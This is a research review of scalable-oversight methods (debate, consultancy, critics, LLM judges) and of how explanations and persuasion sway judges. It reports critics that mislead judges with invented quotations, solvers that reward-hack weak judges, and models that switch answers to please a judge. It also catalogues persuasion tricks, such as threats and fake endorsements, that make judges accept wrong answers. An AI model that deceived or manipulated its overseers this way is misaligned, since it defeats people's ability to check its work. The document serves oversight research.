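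A further experiment compared training a critic to recognize errors with training it to convince the judge of them. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for giving a verdict that matched the gold label, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

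The weakened judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic helped, even though the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply helped further and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

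Wells and colleagues trained solvers and critics on mathematics problems at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. Accuracy can rise even as a judge deteriorates because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so the solver can still improve if the judge rejects correct solutions slightly less often than wrong ones.

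Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Difficulty may explain part of the difference, but the teams also used different models and judges. In both projects, critics learned to mislead the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate training as promising, with judge exploitation still an open problem.

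### Arguments without an answer key

Moral questions have no answer key, so a judge can only assess how good an argument is. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model at Google DeepMind to argue about 156 dilemmas drawn from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared every pair in both orders and learned to write more like the winners. Before training, when the model judged other people's arguments and gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time.

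Training made the model more decisive but did not improve its judgement. On ambiguous moral choices, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Indirect replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable, a task with a reference answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. By its own scoring, the model also accepted the user's framing of a situation more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and a larger judge confirmed the increase.

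The writing changed in ways that could help identify a trained model. "Must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. Sentences got shorter, but answers grew from about 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty. Most of the changes linked to the reward were in the direction associated with higher reward. The style was much the same when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on synthetic dilemmas, so it did not come from the novels.

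These features are weak evidence about any single answer. Four examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more direct and consistent, so a decisive style isn't proof of training. No one tested whether people found the new arguments more persuasive. The result is most troubling for developers who treat consistency as a sign of reliability. A test that reorders the options and checks whether the verdict changes would have made the trained model look more trustworthy, even though it had become slightly worse at the fables.

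## Debates and one-sided arguments before a judge

Training a model against a judge changes both its answers and its arguments. Researchers can study the arguments alone by telling a model which answer to defend, right or wrong, and seeing whether a judge accepts it. They can then add an opponent to measure how much its criticism helps the judge. These experiments don't use reinforcement learning, though some involve selecting the most persuasive of several drafts.

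### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a system trained to win should learn to be honest, because every false statement gives its opponent something to refute.

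The judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question. Suppose a debater claims there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent challenges it. The debater must then split that half the same way. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

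Irving and colleagues compare debate to complexity classes, treating the judge as an efficient algorithm. Without help, the judge can solve the problems in P. By checking a solution from one adviser, it can solve those in NP. With two perfect debaters, it can solve those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, which is believed to be far larger than NP. They offer this only as an analogy. The proof assumes that the opponent always finds which half of a claim is wrong and that the judge never errs on the last step. They worry about the second assumption because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

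Their one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

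The counting game works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones. Only one of these is false, but neither side can feasibly work out which.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into a thousand ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. The opponent can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but finding the false claim would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. In such cases, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can do no better than guess.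 In this example, a guess would be right about one time in a thousand.

In this example the opponent could show the judge the test itself, but most questions have no such test. The judge may then face a long argument in which nobody can find a flaw. Accepting such arguments lets liars win, but rejecting them punishes honest debaters whose correct arguments are equally hard to check. Under the proposed remedy, the second player gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of naming the false one. This should make it hard for a debater who also can't tell which claim is false to exploit the other's uncertainty. This is a theoretical result, and the debates in the experiments below are too short to test it. An obfuscated argument would also defeat any detector that works by locating the faulty step.

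### Consultancy and the hidden story

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it, but no one argues the other side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF in which the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Real models, however, usually argue for the answer they would choose, which is often right. Accuracy in consultancy therefore measures how well judges can tell right answers from wrong ones, not how often users are misled.

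Michael and colleagues used the QuALITY reading questions, as Wen's team later did, but their judges read only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified, not the story itself. The stories were fictional, so judges could rarely guess the answer. The arguers were either people, most of them from New York University's debate team, or GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with GPT-4 Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument.

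| Study | Arguers | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The second row is the exception because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, and an opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the consultant is lying. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a correct one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

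Skilled consultants misled judges mainly through omission. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wants the judge to see that evidence. But in 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest side had overlooked or misused something important. The ten-point advantage for human debate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team added consultancy partway through data collection.

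Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguers were. They did this partly with best-of-N sampling, in which another model, which had not seen the story, picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. They rated each debater's persuasiveness on the Elo scale from chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance of winning. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. More persuasive debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, who argue for one answer without an opponent, made the judge less accurate.

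In consultancy, selection increased acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. Selection is a very simple way to optimize for persuasion, and it had this effect without further training. Adding an opponent reversed the effect, but this result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the dishonest side could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

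### When the judge can see what the debaters see

Debate may help a judge who cannot read the story simply because the debaters reveal parts of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps with reasoning by adding questions on mathematics, logic, science and images, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four model judges, three of which were weaker.

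Debate gave better results than consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with the judge answering alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make the debaters more persuasive without making the judges more accurate.

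Kenton and colleagues also examined consultants that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, these consultants were right 84% of the time. The judges found them about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong, so the answers a judge accepted would be correct about 84% of the time, no better than if it had accepted every answer.

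When an opponent challenged these chosen answers, judges caught many more of the wrong ones but also rejected some more of the correct ones. With a hidden article, where the consultant was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall in consultancy than in debate, even though they let more errors through. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would pick consultancy, which is worse at catching convincing errors.

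Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed the assigned positions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

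The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. This score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the problem for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
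|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The gain depended on the prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points in the first row.

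Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the fourth pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the fifth it was only 0.7 points better. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, but this more obvious explanation did not predict where debate would help.

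The evidence for the two conditions is limited. Both held in three pairings and neither held in two, so these results cannot show that both are necessary. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. The first condition is still useful because a developer can test it on problems with gold labels before relying on a critic.

In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. Debate mainly passed the critic's ability on to the judge, so an error that the critic misses will probably get past the judge too. When critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong solution rather than invented an objection to a correct one.

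Removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in these pairings, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving them out would cost less, but the result gives little support to the original hypothesis that an opponent exposes a liar by pursuing the lie from one statement to the next.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people start out less neutral than the judges of the hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

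Debate helped people with mainstream views mainly by making them less likely to abandon correct answers, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported a similar pattern for claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and each person judged only one claim. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

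About half of the debate group's 16-point gain only brought it up to the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply about 90 judges in this group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the final 9-point difference between the groups has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The result agrees with the larger COVID-19 study, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change. The researchers also prompted some judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic. With these judges, debate improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but still did not help Claude Sonnet 4.

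Starting accuracy explains part of the contrast with Khan's model judges, which were much more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Those judges could not have known what happened in a story hidden from them. The newer judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so a debate could add less to their knowledge and turn more correct answers into wrong ones. The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Both Gemma judges, from 2024 and 2026, may have been too weak to follow the arguments, while a judge as capable as the debaters gains little from them. But no experiment varied this gap while keeping everything else the same.

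The choice of baseline can also make similar results look contradictory. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, Rahman and colleagues found that accuracy was 19 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The October 2026 study compared the same model's accuracy before and after debate and found no improvement. Both results can hold because debate can do less harm than a consultant who is wrong half the time, yet leave the judge no more accurate than it was without any arguments.

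### Does truth have a persuasive advantage?

Rahman's consultancies allow a fairly direct test because the same model defended both true and false positions, sometimes to people who had just given the opposite answer. The table shows how many people changed their minds, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Consultant's position | Person's first answer | Sessions | Changed their answer |
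|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 83 | 62 (75%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 140 | 71 (51%) |
| Correct | Correct | 135 | 14 (10%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 17 (19%) |

A correct consultant changed the minds of 75% of the people who disagreed with it, and a wrong consultant changed 51%. Accuracy still did not rise, because 79 people switched to the right answer and 85 switched to the wrong one. More people had started with the right answer than with the wrong one, so more could be misled than corrected. People accepted 84% of the correct positions and 63% of the wrong ones.

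Suppose a share p of people start out right, a correct consultant converts a share t of those who disagree, and a wrong consultant converts a share f. If each consultant is equally common and only those who disagree change their minds, consultancy improves accuracy only when

(1 − p)t > pf, or p < t/(t + f)

With t = 0.75 and f = 0.51, the limit is about 60%, and groups that start above it lose more correct answers than they gain. This may help explain why consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% in the October 2026 study. But the 24-point advantage for truth may not come entirely from the arguments. People who start out wrong may be less sure of their answers, and claims that people often get wrong may differ from other claims.

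Debates give truth a similar but uneven advantage. In Kenton's 2024 experiments, every debater was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer. In Khan's experiments, this advantage grew with the debater's skill, but in Kenton's it did not clearly grow on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The advantage is also harder to interpret on those questions, because a judge who already knows the answer will choose the correct side whatever the debaters say. When the judge can't read the story, the advantage must come from the arguments and quotations.

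The correct answer can also lose its advantage when judges confer. In the October 2026 study, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each given a true or false belief in its prompt, discussed a debate they had read. Judges with a true belief who were in the minority gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, most clearly with seven judges. The copies may have held on to false beliefs more firmly because they were following their prompts, so the wrong arguments were not necessarily better.

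Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models persuade better when they argue for what they believe. They gave four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same after rewording. The models then debated with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the model's view, it rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence. A well-made argument was therefore not a sign that the model held the view or that the judge would accept it.

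Sincere arguments may have had an advantage because the judge already agreed with them. The judge chose the same side of a given question in 78–86% of repeated trials, regardless of which model defended that side. If the judge shares most of the debaters' views, a model defending its own view is usually defending the judge's view too. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this agreement from persuasive skill, and without correct answers to the questions, it cannot test whether arguing for the correct answer helps.

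Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they switched much less often without the description. A model trying to persuade may therefore change its answer as well as its argument, and experiments that assign the answers cannot detect a change of answer.

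## Tests that keep the answer fixed and change the explanation

When a judge accepts more of a trained model's wrong answers, the model may be arguing better, or it may be making different mistakes that are harder to spot. One way to tell is to show a judge the same question and answer several times, with a different explanation each time or none at all. Because the question and answer don't change, any systematic change in the verdict must come from the explanation. If the test includes correct answers too, it can also show whether the explanation makes the judge worse at telling right from wrong or only more willing to accept answers in general.

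### The JUPE benchmark

Cai and colleagues built JUPE, a set of 250 questions about images, on this principle. The 180 questions in its main set cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 wrongly. Fourteen judges, who could see the image but had no reference answer, then rated each answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

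The judges saw each answer alone and with five kinds of text:

- A plain explanation justified the answer after the fact.
- A step-by-step explanation gave the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering.
- A persuasive explanation was a rewrite of that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement.
- An empty explanation was generic text that would fit any image.
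- A mismatched explanation was the reasoning for a different question in the same field.

The prompts specified 80 to 100 words for each of the first three kinds, so length can't explain much of the difference between them. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
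| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with plain explanations, 13.8 with step-by-step ones and 12.5 with persuasive ones. Rejection of correct answers fell almost as much. The average rates in the first two rows give a rough idea of what changed. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so

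d' = 0.729 − 0.192 = 0.54 and c = −½(0.729 + 0.192) = −0.46

With a plain explanation they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, so

d' = 1.146 − 0.533 = 0.61 and c = −½(1.146 + 0.533) = −0.84

The criterion fell by 0.38, while discriminability barely changed. Because z is nonlinear, these figures only approximate the last two columns of the table, which average the changes calculated for each judge.

The small change in discriminability is uncertain. For plain explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26. That is wide relative to the starting value of about 0.54, so a sizeable gain or loss could have gone undetected.

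When shown an explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers that they had called definitely incorrect without one. With empty text they accepted only 10% of these, so the presence of text alone does not account for the effect. However, the empty text may have made judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, because it ended with a statement of only "moderate confidence".

Mismatched explanations made judges reject far more wrong answers, but also more than half of the correct ones. Counting only the errors caught would make these irrelevant explanations look very helpful. To avoid crediting general suspicion, *Beyond Accuracy* records whether an overseer that rejects an error also names the requirement the error violates.

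The main effect also appeared with explanations from other models and on another set of images. On that set, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%, and adding a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it to 50.3%. The box showed where the object was, but an object can be in the picture without being the right answer.

Explanations raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers more when the explanation and answer formed a single response, as they usually do in a chatbot's reply. The ratings rose by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points when the two were separate.

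### Rhetoric did not predict the damage

The most important result for detection comes from ratings of rhetoric in the persuasive explanations. Three models, shown only the question and the explanation, rated each one from 1 to 5. Rhetoric meant anything beyond describing the evidence that pushed the reader towards the answer, such as urgency or flattery. The raters agreed closely about which techniques used more rhetoric. Average ratings for the 41 techniques ranged from 1.84 to 2.97, compared with about 1.5 for plain and step-by-step explanations.

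The rank correlation between these ratings and how much each technique reduced correct rejections was 0.00. Threats, rated highest, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while packing in information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4 points.

Some techniques worked better than others, at least on these questions and judges. Cai and colleagues produced two versions of every persuasive explanation, one by a writer model that could see the image and one by a writer model that could not. Across techniques, the average losses for the two versions correlate at about 0.8, by calculation from the published figures, so the differences between techniques are not only noise, even though individual judges disagreed about which techniques worked best. The correlation of zero therefore means that the amount of rhetoric does not explain those differences, although with only 41 techniques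 a weak correlation of up to about 0.3 remains possible. The ratings also stayed below 3 out of 5 on average, so the result may not extend to very heavy rhetoric.

The persuasive explanations were rewrites of the step-by-step ones, and judges rejected about the same share of wrong answers with either version. A filter for rhetoric would tend to flag the rewrites and pass the originals, even though the originals misled judges about as often.

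Other measures of the text were no more useful as warning signs. Fluency, reading level and variety of vocabulary differed little between the three kinds of explanation that swayed judges. The empty text had the highest reading level, so sophisticated wording alone was not enough to sway judges. A model that tests whether one passage implies another did distinguish explanations that supported the answer from the empty and mismatched ones. But a good explanation of a correct answer also supports it, so support can't be a sign of error.

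Rhetoric added to a finished solution also has a small and uneven effect. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added lines to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, such as a claim that an expert had validated the work. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The strongest of the seven techniques was telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before, which raised scores by an average of 3.55%.

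That average includes only the cases in which the score rose. For GPT-4o, the score fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and adding a claim that most people agreed with the solution lowered it on all six sets. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but this is true only in the sense that at least one technique worked on each judge. Combining techniques had a larger effect, and the ten best pairs raised one judge's scores by 3% to 11%. The study did not include correct solutions, so it can't separate a change in criterion from a change in discriminability.

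### Judges that resisted, and instructions that barely helped

Two of JUPE's 14 judges did not become more willing to accept answers when shown explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by almost the same amount whether the explanation was plain, step-by-step, persuasive or empty. GPT-5.6 Luna's discriminability rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.29 with empty ones. Much of the 0.50 gain may therefore have had nothing to do with the explanations' content.

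Cai and colleagues set each commercial judge's hidden reasoning to the lowest level its developer allowed. That level was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro and minimal or none for the others, so a little extra reasoning might explain Gemini's resistance. In a separate test, though, explanations still raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points when the models reasoned in writing before their verdicts, compared with about 14 points when they did not.

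Knowing the answer didn't fully protect judges either. JUPE's other 70 questions were easy and paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of them correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of the wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Cai and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. These judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 24.4% of those that had a persuasive one.

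| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Warnings had almost no effect. Asking for caution worked best, but two small Gemma models accounted for about three quarters of the average gain. The other eight judges gained only two points on average.

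The weak result for solving the problem first is only weak evidence against that method in general. The judges had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to work out an answer, and they could already see the explanation. The method worked far better in Zhou's experiment, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer.

If explanations only lower the criterion, a developer with some gold labels could compensate by requiring a more confident verdict before accepting an answer. This would work poorly when only some answers come with explanations, because one threshold can't suit answers both with and without them.

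### Raw reasoning can make strong judges stricter

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the long reasoning a model produces before it answers, rather than a polished explanation. Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of one set of 500 factual questions correctly. The table compares verdicts on these answers with and without the reasoning, using figures calculated from the published rates.

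| Judge | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

The small judge accepted nearly everything once it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors, and DeepSeek's accuracy did rise from 63% to 76%. However, most of the answers were wrong, so any judge that rejected more of them would have improved. Neither strong judge got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that on these questions they mainly became more likely to reject answers in general.

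Raw reasoning often contains doubts that would make a judge suspicious. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources might say 1957, the correct year. Text written for an evaluator's approval would probably leave out that doubt. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

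Tu and colleagues also inserted correct but irrelevant facts into the reasoning to make it less fluent, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Fluency therefore affects verdicts, but this test doesn't show that extra fluency makes judges more likely to accept an answer.

### Rebuttals and rival answers

Explanations can also lead a model to change an answer it has already given. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models by having them answer multiple-choice questions, then challenging each with a conflicting answer from another model. The challenging answer stayed fixed while the amount of the other model's reasoning shown with it varied. When a model's first answer was wrong, the challenging answer was always correct. The table shows how often models adopted the challenging answer on average, with d' and c calculated from these averages.

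| Challenge | Adopted if correct | Adopted if wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, neutral wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| About half the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.77 | −1.08 |

Adding the full reasoning lowered the criterion by 0.88 and barely changed discriminability (d'), much as in JUPE. The reasoning was another model's ordinary work on the question, not written to persuade. The d' values reflect both the quality of the arguments and the models' confidence in their first answers, which is probably higher when those answers are right.

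The blunt assertion in the last row changed the models' answers most often, even though it gave no reasons, so its effect looks more like sycophancy than persuasion by argument. The conversational setting also mattered when the challenge included full reasoning, as the same models chose a wrong challenging answer 45% of the time when it came as a user's reply, but 31% of the time when they judged the two answers side by side.

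Kim and Khashabi also had another model score the reasoning in 319 cases. Successful rebuttals scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer on a 25-point scale, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower. These scores therefore predicted which rebuttals succeeded, unlike JUPE's rhetoric ratings. But correct reasoning probably scores higher too, so the result does not show that models respond to polish rather than correctness.

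Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used two rival answers instead. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a false one forcefully, and a judge chose between them and rated its confidence. Their measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR), gives more weight to confident mistakes:

CW-POR = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

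If a judge chooses the false answer in 30 of 100 cases and is equally confident throughout, the CW-POR is 30%. If its confidence averages 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right, the CW-POR rises to 39%.

The five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, generally had their lowest CW-POR when both answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words. These results can't isolate the effect of forceful language, because Agarwal and Khanna never had a model defend the false answer neutrally or the correct one forcefully. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, so a judge may have chosen a false answer because it was already likely to give that answer.

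### Prompted explanations and trained ones

None of these experiments trained a model to write explanations that the judges would accept. JUPE's prompts also required persuasive explanations to keep the original evidence and not invent visual details, which ruled out the fabricated or more carefully selected evidence that misled people in Wen's experiment. During training, a model can also learn tricks that are not on a list of known techniques, such as the fake judge's commentary that appeared in Kenton's one-player runs. The zero correlation therefore doesn't rule out rhetoric as a sign of approval training. Because the answer is fixed, these tests also can't detect a model that learns to choose errors that are easier to defend.

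Part of Wen's experiment comes closer to a test that changes only the explanation. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so when the models from before and after training both got a question wrong, they argued for the same answer. Evaluators accepted that answer far more often when the argument came from the model after training.

Unlike JUPE's judges, those evaluators did not also accept more correct answers, so they became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Training for approval may do damage that adding an explanation does not. But the evaluators were people, the study compared two explanations rather than an explanation with none, and the training had cut the stories short. A cleaner test would have a model explain the same correct and wrong answers before and after approval training, then show both sets of explanations to the same judges.

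## When people are persuaded: information, arguments and accuracy

The largest experiment on how models persuade people used political opinions, which have no right answers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with British adults, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. In some conversations, the researchers also selected the replies most likely to persuade, so the study shows how this selection affects accuracy.

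### Selecting replies that change minds

Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. Across the three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

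The team trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At every turn, the team chose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates (best-of-N sampling).

Selection added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two Llama 3.1 models. It added only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less. OpenAI's own training made a larger difference, with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The team estimated that ten times as much computation in pretraining would add 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.4 points.

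The team also compared eight prompts. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6, or 27% more. An instruction to appeal to the person's moral values had a smaller effect than the basic instruction.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. The study classed claims rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the models' claim counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, and the accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84.

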